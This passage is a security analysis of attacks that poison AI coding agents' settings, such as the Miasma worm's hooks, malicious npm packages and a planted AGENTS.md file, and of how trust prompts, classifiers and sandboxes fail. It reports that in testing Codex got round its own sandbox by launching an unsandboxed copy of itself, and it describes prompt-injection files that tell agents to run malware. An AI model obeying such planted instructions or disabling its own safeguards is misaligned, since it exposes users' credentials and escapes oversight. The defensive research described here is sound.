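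Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* (2026) attributes such interviews to a group aligned with North Korea. The company, which sells security products, scanned public code hosts in late March 2026 and found 523 malicious task files. Of these, 392 downloaded malware, and the other 131 launched malware disguised as a font or image in the same repository. More than 750 repositories contained a separate malicious JavaScript program, which runs when someone builds the project.

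The campaign spreads through its victims' repositories. A developer who commits the interview project, or reuses parts of it, may also commit the task file, since file managers hide the `.vscode` folder by default. The attackers also use their access to her machine to add the JavaScript to her other repositories. They rewrite her latest commit but keep its original author, date and message. In 101 repositories, Trend Micro found the script that rewrites the commit, and it treats the script's presence as direct evidence that the attackers had controlled a developer's machine.

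On 2 March, the attackers changed all four repositories of Neutralinojs, an open-source project with 8,400 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), and nobody noticed for three days. The repository totals can't be read as numbers of victims, because some of the 750 repositories belong to the attackers and one infected developer can account for several others.

### npm packages that carried session hooks

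In May 2026, five npm packages appeared within an hour of each other under names that imitated real ones, such as `auth-javascript` for `auth-js`. SafeDep, which sells tools for detecting malicious packages, found them and reported in *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* that they came from two accounts, `superbase` and `micresoft`. Each package contained the same credential-stealing program and a `.claude/settings.json` with a `SessionStart` hook to run it.

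An install script ran the program as soon as the developer installed the package, which would have infected the machine even if the hook never ran. The hook was meant to run the program again whenever she started Claude Code. The hook would probably work only if she started Claude Code inside the package's folder or copied the settings file into her project, because npm puts each package in its own folder under `node_modules`, while Claude Code reads the settings of the project where she starts it. SafeDep says that the hook fires in any project that uses the package, but it describes only the packages' contents, not a session in which the hook ran.

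OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026), the public record for `auth-javascript`, now includes a finding by Google's open-source security team that the package belongs to a campaign called IronWorm. The campaign's malware also steals from cryptocurrency wallets, and uses stolen GitHub and npm credentials to infect the victim's repositories and publish more malicious packages. Neither OSV nor SafeDep says how many people installed the five packages.

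According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5789* (June 2026), running the npm package `claude-cup` started a script that read the stored credentials for cloud services, containers and npm in every user's home folder on the machine. This worked wherever npm put the package's files. Once the package's hooks were in place, the script also ran at every Claude Code tool call, so it could pick up credentials that the developer saved later.

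### Miasma

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, it is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm whose code a group called TeamPCP published in May 2026. Researchers first reported Miasma on 1 June, in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages.

On 3 June the Miasma worm spread in two waves at once, one of which put malicious versions of 57 packages on npm. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes the other, which added files directly to GitHub repositories. That evening, five repositories belonging to one maintainer received the same commit within 49 seconds. The largest, `mantine-datatable`, had 1,225 stars. The commit was labelled as a dependency update, but it added a 4.3 MB malicious script, `.github/setup.js`, and four settings files that could start the script. It also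 changed `package.json` so that running the project's tests would start the script.

The commit listed GitHub's automation account as its author, a name anyone can use, and carried a tag that stopped automated builds from running. The speed of the commits suggests that a program made them with a stolen access token. About 25 seconds before the first commit, a new public repository for stolen data appeared on GitHub. This timing fits the worm stealing a token, uploading what it had found and then using the token on the victim's repositories. SafeDep has not confirmed how the attackers got into this maintainer's account.

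Seven kinds of file started the script across the campaign. The table draws on SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code*. The first five were in the `mantine-datatable` commit, and the last two were in other repositories.

| File | Program | What triggers the script | What can stop it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | A session starts | Folder trust |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI | A session starts | Folder trust, and a new warning if the hook's command changes |
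| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor | The agent reads the rule and follows it | The model may decline |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Visual Studio Code | The folder opens | The editor's trust prompt |
| `package.json` | npm | Someone runs the project's tests | Nothing |
| `composer.json` | Composer, which installs PHP packages | Someone installs the project's dependencies | Nothing |
| `Gemfile` | Bundler, which installs Ruby packages | Someone runs any Bundler command | Nothing |

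The file for Cursor contains a prompt injection, not a hook. The injected text presents running the script as a required step in setting up the project, similar to the most successful wording in the 2025 tests of Cursor.

SafeDep first reported that opening an infected folder runs the script "with no further interaction". It corrected this in a later article, explaining that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code all prompt users to confirm that they trust a folder first. Claude Code doesn't show this prompt in scripted mode. SafeDep points out that it also doesn't show it when a malicious commit arrives in a repository the developer has already trusted. This made Miasma more dangerous than a malicious repository from a stranger, because the worm changed established projects that people were already working on.

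The same article links the Claude Code file to CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. But Miasma's hook was an ordinary one that ran after the developer trusted the folder, so patching those flaws would not have stopped it.

The script ran a program that collected credentials for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services, and posted them to public repositories the attackers had created. Tenable, another security company, reports that the worm also searches the developer's home directory for settings files belonging to known AI tools and adds a `SessionStart` hook to each. Deleting the infected repository therefore doesn't remove the worm.

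*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a later version of Miasma that spreads by using a single stolen GitHub token to add the settings files to every repository the victim can change. Miasma may then steal another token from each developer who opens one of those repositories.

SafeDep searched GitHub for the two agent hooks and found 123 infected repositories across dozens of accounts, though its later article gives 121. The search covered only each repository's default branch, so the true number was probably higher. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that a second search on 11 June found 123 repositories in 56 accounts, with the script on 665 branches. The second count combined the earlier list with a new search, so the matching totals don't mean that no repositories had been cleaned. Nearly all the cleaned repositories belonged to organisations with a security team.

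Microsoft was one of them. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the attackers used a contributor's account to add the files to `Azure/durabletask`, which holds code for a Microsoft software library. They had used the same account in May to publish infected versions of a related Python package. They backdated the new commit to March 2020 and described it as a code change, although it changed no code.

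On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations within 105 seconds. One of them, `functions-action`, ran inside other companies' build systems, so their builds stopped working too. Fogel says the worm reached all 73 repositories, but that is the number GitHub disabled, not the number found to be infected. OpenSourceMalware, writing before anyone had inspected the repositories, called the connection with Miasma circumstantial. Kurmi's account of the commit confirms the connection for `Azure/durabletask`, and SafeDep also lists `Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning`.

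Microsoft said it removed repositories while it investigated and restored all of them after review, according to a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. It also said it notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded content from the repositories. None of these accounts establishes how many people ran the script.

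SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* (2026) reports that copies of Miasma's source code appeared on GitHub within days of the attack, probably through compromised accounts. This makes later attacks harder to attribute, because anyone can now adapt the worm. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) reports that an August wave from the same malware family compromised more than 440 npm packages.

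### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's monitoring software for AI agents stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. None of the package's code ran. The agent was working in the Downloads folder and following a file there called `AGENTS.md`, a filename that Codex and several other agents check for project instructions. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes the file as 13 KB of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines. It included an instruction near the end to install the package as preparation for the user's task.

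Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* acknowledges that nobody knows how the file got there, although its headline says that attackers are placing such files "From the Web". In the company's test, a web page it controlled saved a file called `AGENTS.md` to the Downloads folder when the visitor clicked away. A website is therefore a plausible source, but another program on the machine could also have written the file, or the user could have downloaded it as part of something else.

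The case shows that someone wrote a file to misuse a coding agent, that the file reached a company's machine, and that an agent tried to carry out at least one of its instructions. The evidence that the file can poison an agent's settings comes from Forever Security's laboratory tests, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*.

For Codex, the company ran the original file on an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts. It added an MCP server called `project-tools` to `~/.codex/config.toml`, with a start command that installs the malicious package. Codex's sandbox blocked network access, so the model started another copy of Codex with the sandbox and permission prompts turned off. Because the new server was in the user configuration, every later Codex session would load it.

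In the Claude Code test, instructions in `CLAUDE.md` directed Claude Code to set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in the folder's `.claude/settings.json` to the address of another server. This worked in about half of the attempts. Claude Code normally asks for approval before such a change, and the model often refused, so the result doesn't show how much protection the approval prompt and the model each provided. In about a fifth of attempts, the attack went on to run code in the same session. Cornelißen gives these rates without the number of attempts. They don't show that Codex is easier to attack than Claude Code, because the two agents received different instructions.

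After the address changed, Claude Code sent the user's sign-in token to the other server. Forever Security used the token with Anthropic's real API, which answered as if the requests came from the user. Backslash Security had only read the permissions on such a token, so the new test adds proof that a thief can run models with it. Forever Security calls this account takeover, but the term implies more power than the thief has, which is to impersonate the user within the token's permissions. The permissions Backslash found don't allow the thief to create API keys, and none of them appears to give control over the account's password or sign-in details.

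Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow instruction files. This is true of reading the file, but an agent's maker can still restrict the later steps by requiring approval for changes to the agent's own settings and preventing a model from starting a second copy without a sandbox.

The company also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions in Downloads folders on customers' machines, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*.

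The sample consists of organisations that bought a product for monitoring agents, so they may use agents more than other companies do. "Half of customers" is a share of organisations, so a company with thousands of developers would count even if only one of them had started an agent in Downloads once. The 1,300 sessions don't show how common the habit is without the total number of sessions. These figures measure an opportunity for attack, and the company reports one planted file.

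### A fake extension in Cursor's marketplace

Later in October, a trojanised Claude Code extension, a harmful program presented as the real one, appeared briefly in Cursor's marketplace. According to Trent (2026), in *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain*, it gave the attacker remote access to developers' machines through SSH, a standard way of logging in to another computer. The attacker didn't have to compromise Anthropic's own releases.

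This attack overlaps with configuration poisoning but isn't a clear example of it. An extension is already a program, so installing it can be enough to run the attacker's code without changing the agent's settings. Like the imitation npm packages, the attack relied on a developer choosing the wrong item from a public catalogue.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Miasma provides the strongest evidence that real attackers use agent settings. Its commits were public, several companies examined them independently, and the hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI served only to start the worm. The evidence for other settings is weaker. In Forever Security's case, an agent followed a planted file on a real machine, but the change to Codex's list of MCP servers and the redirected API address both come only from testing.

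Calculating an infection rate would require knowing how many developers opened a poisoned project and how many of their machines then ran the attacker's program. The reports mostly count repositories, files and packages. A repository with 1,225 stars may have many users who never open its source code in an editor, and a package's download total includes automated builds. OX Security estimated that the packages hit in August reach projects with over 2 billion monthly downloads, but this figure describes potential reach, not infections.

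Even a complete list of infected machines would not show how often agent settings were responsible. Miasma put several triggers in the same repository that all started the same script. A developer might have trusted the folder in Claude Code, opened it in Visual Studio Code or run the tests, and the stolen credentials would look the same in each case. Investigators would need records from the machine showing which program started the script.

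The searches are also more likely to find attacks that reuse the same code. SafeDep could find infected repositories because Miasma used the same hook command in all of them, and Trend Micro searched for markers that recur in the interview campaign's code. Neither search covers private repositories, where many companies keep their code. An attacker who wrote a different setting for each target and kept it out of public repositories would probably not appear in either count.

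## Trust and permission prompts in product comparisons and vendor rulings

Except in scripted mode, the Miasma worm's hook for Claude Code ran only in folders that a developer had agreed to trust. In an established project, the developer might have agreed months before the malicious commit arrived. Researchers and the makers of coding agents disagree about how much that one agreement should permit. In 2026, several security companies tested the trust and permission prompts of competing products, and the makers mostly ruled that the products were working as intended.

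### What each prompt asks

An agent asks for folder trust once, before it loads the project's settings, and remembers the answer. Permission prompts come later, when the model proposes particular actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code session in manual mode starts with read-only permissions. The program asks before it edits a file or runs a command, except for a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `git status`.

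A developer answering the trust dialog can judge only the folder's current contents, and she usually has to open the settings files herself to see what they contain. Permission prompts apply only to the model's tool calls, so she won't get one for a startup hook, a changed `PATH` or a new API base URL. An approved action can also affect more than she expects. Claude Code requires approval before its file tools write outside the project folder, but a shell command she approves can write anywhere her account can. A prompt can misstate what the user is approving, so Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises checking the actual command or path as well as the agent's explanation.

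Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for the MCP servers that a project defines, but the project's own settings can include approvals that bypass the prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores these approvals until the developer trusts the folder. The fix for CVE-2025-59536 therefore made servers wait for folder trust, but it didn't guarantee a separate approval prompt afterwards. Since version 2.1.207, approvals in an untracked `.claude/settings.local.json` also wait for folder trust. Earlier versions applied them in folders the developer had never trusted.

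### What four trust dialogs disclosed

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, compares the trust dialogs of four terminal-based agents. Adversa AI sells AI security services, but it published its test files so others can repeat the work. Its researcher Rony Utevsky built a repository that defined an MCP server and included settings that approved it. All four agents ran the server's command, which opened the calculator, as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. Each dialog selected the trusting answer by default, so the user only had to press Enter once.

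| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Awesome Copilot's *Understanding MCP Servers*, a guide for Copilot users, presents the same order of events as a safeguard, because a project's servers don't start until the user has trusted the folder.

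Claude Code's trust dialog disclosed more before version 2.1, when it warned that `.mcp.json` could run code and offered to trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, the dialog asked, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". An MCP server isn't limited to that folder and can read the developer's SSH keys and the source code of her other projects. Anthropic had made the dialog's warning clearer in response to Check Point's first report in 2025, so the newer text undid part of that fix.

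Adversa AI's comparison records what the dialogs disclosed but did not test whether developers who see more make better decisions. Gemini CLI's dialog gave the most information, but an attacker chooses the server name it shows and can use one like `linter` or `formatter`. A dialog that also shows the command, as Amazon Q's now does, gives a careful reader more to judge. Adversa AI reports a version number only for Claude Code, so the other results may not match current releases.

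Adversa AI also found that Claude Code showed a second warning when a project file asked for the mode that bypasses permission prompts, but not when a project file approved its own MCP servers. The warning was in red, with "No, exit" selected. Adversa AI considers the server setting more dangerous, because the server's program runs at startup, whereas bypass mode does nothing until the model calls a tool. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that the extra warning was an additional layer of defence on one of them. It has since stopped project files from turning on bypass mode at all.

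Adversa AI proposes that project files should not be able to approve MCP servers, and that each new server should need its own approval, with refusal as the default. That would stop the attack in *TrustFall*. But a committed hook or a changed `PATH` would still run a program after the same press of Enter, so attackers could use those settings instead.

### Automated builds have no dialog

Adversa AI's test of scripted mode covered only Claude Code, which many projects run on GitHub through an official add-on from Anthropic. The add-on starts Claude Code without a terminal, so no trust dialog appears. It also approves the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker only needs to include a `.mcp.json` file in a proposed change. In a test on Adversa AI's own repository, a server added this way started within seconds and sent the build machine's environment variables, including a secret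 the researchers had planted, to an outside address.

The missing dialog weakens Anthropic's argument that folder trust is the security boundary, because nobody is present during an automated build to grant trust. Adversa AI says the attack needs no human interaction, but that depends on the repository's settings. According to GitHub guidance quoted by Mindgard, a maintainer may have to approve a build of an outsider's change before it starts. Adversa AI recommends running the agent only on branches whose commits someone has already reviewed.

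### When a trusted project changes

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* examines what happens after a developer trusts a project. In February 2026, the company told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did not prompt for approval again when a trusted project's settings changed. In the basic attack, the developer trusts a repository that configures a harmless MCP server. A later commit keeps the server's name but replaces its command. She pulls the commit and starts the agent, which runs the new command without prompting her or showing her what changed.

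Mindgard found nine other ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code. Some ran commands, while others sent data out or injected instructions. In Codex, a changed project file could also affect the sandbox mode, approval policy and choice of model provider. Gemini CLI had the most informative dialog in Adversa AI's comparison, but the dialog appeared only the first time, so adding or altering a server later did not trigger it.

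Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something once and relies on the result later, when the thing it checked may have changed.

Backslash Security explains that Claude Code doesn't detect the change because it stores each trusted folder's path and a flag, but nothing about the contents of the settings. Subfolders inherit trust, and the researchers' home directory was trusted, so any repository beneath it opened without a dialog.

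Anthropic states that when a developer starts Claude Code in her home directory, the program keeps her answer only for that session, but Backslash Security doesn't explain how its home directory came to have a saved entry. A more likely case is a developer who once started Claude Code in the folder that holds all her repositories. If she later clones a stranger's project into that folder, she gets no dialog, and the project's hooks and variables take effect at once.

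Visual Studio Code also passes trust from a parent folder to its subfolders. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* presents this as a convenience and suggests keeping trusted repositories under one parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another. The editor's trust page shows when a folder has inherited trust. Inherited trust works for developers who know the rule and sort their projects accordingly.

### Why the makers declined to change it

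All three makers closed Mindgard's reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic rated the report it received "Informative", OpenAI rated its report informational, and Google marked the Gemini CLI report as intended behaviour that it would not fix. Anthropic also declined the *TrustFall* report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to prevent.

Anthropic holds that developers who trust a project agree to its whole configuration, including later changes. They and their team control those changes through pull requests and code review, as they do for the rest of the code. Developers already accept new source code, tests and build scripts when they pull a colleague's changes, and no program asks them to approve each one before they run the project.

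OpenAI's reviewer likewise pointed out that the user had already trusted the repository, and added that repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. If several tools each prompted the developer about the same commit, the developer could face a series of overlapping questions. Google gave the shortest reply, saying that Gemini CLI ties trust to the folder's path by design.

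Anthropic also argued, in its reply to Backslash Security about credential forwarding, that anyone who can set variables in a developer's shell already controls the developer's machine.

Anthropic has consistently treated flaws that let a repository avoid the trust dialog as vulnerabilities, and it fixes them. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* describes how Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from project settings before deciding whether to show the dialog, so a repository whose settings specified bypass mode could make Claude Code skip the dialog. Anthropic also treated the forged `commondir` file as a vulnerability. The *TrustFall* server ran after the dialog, so Anthropic considered the boundary to have worked.

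Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to set that boundary, but objects that users can't give informed consent to programs the dialog doesn't mention. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports the same distinction and notes that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment before publication.

Mindgard rejects the boundary itself. The dialog appears while the user is looking at a particular set of files, and it doesn't mention future commits. The people who can change the project also change over time, so trust given in January extends to someone who steals a token in March and a contractor who joins in July. Mindgard adds that the trust system exists because people can't inspect every settings file after every update, so telling them to do that makes little sense.

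### A malicious commit to an old project

Suppose a developer trusted a work repository in January. In July an attacker steals a colleague's GitHub token and changes the command of an MCP server that the team has used all year. The developer pulls the latest code and asks her agent to fix a failing test.

The argument about the user's environment doesn't apply here, because the attacker controls a file in the repository and has no access to the user's shell. Code review helps only if the commit goes through it, and Miasma's commits came too fast for anyone to review them first. Where a project does enforce review, the reviewer has to notice a small change among many files, such as Mindgard's example of `npx` becoming `bash` in one of forty files.

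The makers have a stronger argument when they compare settings with other code. The attacker could have changed the failing test itself, or made the test command start a malicious script, as Miasma did. A new prompt about the MCP server would not have blocked either attack. It would protect the developer when she starts the agent only to read or review the code, and it might alert her before she ran anything else, but it would help less if she was about to run the project anyway.

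Teams seldom change the commands in their hooks and server definitions, so an agent that asked for approval only of those changes would rarely interrupt anyone, and approval fatigue is a weak objection to it. Mindgard expects most users to see no such prompts in an ordinary week, but offers no measurements. A team still adjusting its agent settings would see more.

### Approval tied to content

Mindgard's proposed fix uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one character does. When the developer trusts a project, the agent would store a hash of each settings file and of every script those files refer to. It would recalculate the hashes at the start of each session. If one differed, the agent would pause, show the old and new text and who committed the change, and ask the developer for a new decision. If the developer refused, the agent would not start the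 changed program.

Cursor adopted a version of this after Check Point researchers found a flaw they named MCPoison. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that the editor tied a user's approval to an MCP server's name. The researchers committed a server with a harmless command, approved it, and then replaced the command with one that gave them remote access. Cursor ran the replacement without asking, and ran it again each time the user opened the project. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected.

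Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggered a prompt to approve or reject it. Cursor thus treated as a vulnerability the same behaviour that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later called intended.

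According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, including hooks that arrive in plugins. Administrators' hooks don't need review, and an option for automated work turns the check off for a single run. Datadog Security Labs traces the change through three releases. Version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks, version 0.129.0 began hashing each hook's definition, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

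The hash covers only the hook's definition, so it still matches if an attacker rewrites the script that the hook runs, such as the Python file in OpenAI's example. Mindgard's proposal to hash the scripts as well would catch this, but a script can load other files, so the agent's maker would have to decide which of those to hash too.

Datadog Security Labs found in its August test that Codex doesn't apply the same review to MCP servers. Mindgard says that Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the project's configuration for internal use, which OpenAI could use to withdraw trust when the file changes.

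Visual Studio Code, by contrast, now asks for trust in fewer cases. Mindgard cites it as a product that asks again when a server's configuration changes, which was the rule in June 2026. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* then told users they would have to confirm their trust after adding or changing a server, unless they started it directly from the settings file. By November, Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* limited separate trust decisions to servers defined outside the project. Servers defined inside it inherit the folder's trust. Microsoft now tells developers to review server settings, "including changes made by others", before trusting a repository, which leaves them to check later changes themselves.

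The editor became stricter about new folders over the same period. Since a June release (GitHub, 2026), it has opened unfamiliar folders in Restricted Mode, which disables agents, tasks and the terminal until the user trusts the folder through a banner. The user can read the project before deciding, whereas declining Claude Code's dialog closes the program. In both products, she has to trust the folder before the agent can explain the code to her. Restricted Mode also doesn't protect her from a malicious commit to a project she has already trusted, which is the case the older rule on MCP servers covered.

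The table shows what happens when a commit changes a setting in a project the user already trusts.

| Agent and setting | Result of the change | Basis |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor's editor, MCP servers | Asks again | Test of version 1.3 by Charikov and colleagues, 2025 |
| Codex, hooks | Skips the hook until the user reviews it | Documentation from OpenAI |
| Codex, MCP servers | Runs the new command | Report by Mindgard, February 2026 |
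| Gemini CLI, MCP servers | Runs the new command | Report by Mindgard, February 2026 |
| Claude Code, MCP servers | Runs the new command | Report by Mindgard, February 2026 |
| Claude Code, API base URL | Uses the new address | Tests by Backslash Security, July 2026 |
| Visual Studio Code, project MCP servers | Requires no new approval | Documentation from Microsoft, November 2026 |

One product can follow different rules for different settings. Gemini CLI, for example, does warn about a changed hook.

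### How often people approve

A new prompt protects a developer only if she reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to some requests than others.

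Many users also configure their agents to show fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow Python or Node.js, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. During each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop supports OpenAI's point about fatigue and Mindgard's view that prompts should be rare. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing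 of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful on their own machines. The experiment didn't include trust dialogs or changed settings, and the article gives no approval rate for either.

Anthropic addresses prompt fatigue with auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate model that judges each proposed action. Auto mode became the default on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) from the experiment.

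Those figures come from a company explaining why it had changed its product's default, but outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode.

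The second result reveals little about the classifier because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against them on average. Trajectory Labs used a Codex release from July, and OpenAI updated its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

Classifiers do worse when the danger is less obvious. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic finding that the classifier missed 17% of cases in which the agent had actually exceeded its instructions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The summary quotes an older approval rate of 93%, so the test probably predates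 the August improvements.

Auto mode doesn't replace folder trust, because hooks, MCP servers and Git helpers can start without a tool call for the classifier to check. If hostile text leads an agent to edit its own settings, the classifier could block the edit, but only if the edit reaches it. In the test that Machine Heart summarises, many of the risky changes went through as file edits, which the classifier never reviewed.

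## How far sandboxes, containers and devcontainers protect

Permission prompts and classifiers screen an action before it runs, and both sometimes fail. A sandbox or container limits what a program can reach while it runs, even if someone carelessly approved the program. It protects against a poisoned setting only if the program that the setting starts runs inside it, and with the sandboxes built into coding agents, that program often runs outside.

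### How the four boundaries work

An operating-system sandbox applies rules to an ordinary process on the developer's machine. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and bubblewrap, a small program for Linux. The agent attaches the rules when it starts a shell command. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then checks each attempt to open a file or connect to a server against the rules, and any process the command starts inherits them. On Linux, Claude Code also gives the command a private network with no link to the real one. The command can reach outside servers only through a proxy on the same machine, which compares the requested hostname with a list of allowed domains, as Anthropic explains.

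A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system and usually its own network. It shares the host's kernel, but its processes can't access the host's files unless whoever starts the container mounts a host folder inside it. An attacker could escape through a flaw in the shared kernel, but may not need to if someone mounted a folder carelessly.

A devcontainer is a container that an editor such as Visual Studio Code builds from files in the repository's `.devcontainer` folder. Those files specify the software, mounts, environment variables and setup commands, so the project's author configures the container that is supposed to isolate the project.

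A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes it as the option with the strongest separation and the most setup work. Developers can avoid that work by using Anthropic's cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines that the company manages.

For each boundary, a developer needs to know whether the poisoned component runs inside it, whether that component can write settings that a program outside will read, which credentials are inside, and which servers the component can reach.

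### What the agents confine by default

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. GitHub (2026) released a preview of a local sandbox for Copilot in June, focusing at first on shell commands. In Visual Studio Code, users can turn on sandboxing for a Copilot session. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists the feature as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows.

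All of these sandboxes confine the shell commands the model issues, but they differ in how they treat the agent's other parts. The table draws on Anthropic's guides, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions*, Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* and GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

| Agent | Sandbox | Agent's own file edits | Hooks | MCP servers | Network access for sandboxed commands |
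| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Off by default | Outside; permission rules apply | Outside | Local servers outside | No domains allowed at first |
| Codex | On by default | Need approval beyond the workspace | Not stated | Separate controls | Off |
| GitHub Copilot | User turns it on | Outside in Visual Studio Code | Not stated | Inside by default in the command-line program; optional in Visual Studio Code | On |

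None of these sandboxes controls where the agent sends its model requests. Anthropic states that Claude Code sends prompts and files to the configured provider with or without a sandbox. Codex also has to reach its model, even though the commands it runs have no network access. A poisoned API base URL therefore redirects the agent's model requests whether the sandbox is on or off.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would not have contained Miasma's `SessionStart` hook or the MCP server in *TrustFall*, because both run outside it. The `apiKeyHelper` script and the status line command also run outside it. The sandbox is more useful against prompt injection and model responses altered by a malicious relay, because it confines any shell command that results. It does not confine the resulting file edits, which the permission rules control.

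Copilot's command-line program is stricter about MCP servers, since it runs them inside the sandbox once the user turns it on. But the program allows outbound connections by default, so a malicious server could send the attacker whatever it can read, though it could not read folders outside its permitted paths.

The agents also differ in what they do when they can't create the sandbox. If a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs the command without a sandbox, and it always does so on native Windows. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if the system can't enforce the chosen policy, and the Copilot app lets the command fail.

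A command that fails inside Claude Code's sandbox may run again outside it. The model can request this retry, and in manual mode the developer gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed". But if she has a rule that lets the command run without a prompt, the retry runs without one too. She can turn retries off, but before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn them back on.

Project configuration can also weaken the sandbox. Unless the user or an administrator has locked the policy, a repository's `.claude/settings.json` can list commands to run outside it. Claude Code checks those commands against its permission rules, but the same file can contain rules that allow them. Claude Code does ignore any project setting that would turn off file restrictions altogether.

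### Putting the whole agent inside

A boundary around the entire agent also covers the hooks and servers it starts. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a lightweight option still in beta, applies the Seatbelt or bubblewrap rules to the whole Claude Code process. A container or virtual machine covers the same processes if the developer starts the agent inside it.

The table follows a poisoned hook or local MCP server under each arrangement.

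| Boundary | Where the hook or server runs | Settings it can write that a program outside reads | Credentials it can reach | Servers it can reach |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Outside | Any that the developer can change | All of the developer's | Any |
| Sandbox runtime | Inside | Those in writable folders, unless a rule protects them | Those in files and variables it can read | Domains the developer allows |
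| Container | Inside | Those in writable mounts | Those that someone mounts or passes in | Those the container's network allows |
| Devcontainer | Inside, though the project can also run a command on the host | Those in writable mounts, which the project can request | As for a container, plus any the editor forwards | Those the container's network allows |
| Virtual machine | Inside | Those in writable shared folders | Those that someone copies or passes in | Those the machine's network allows |

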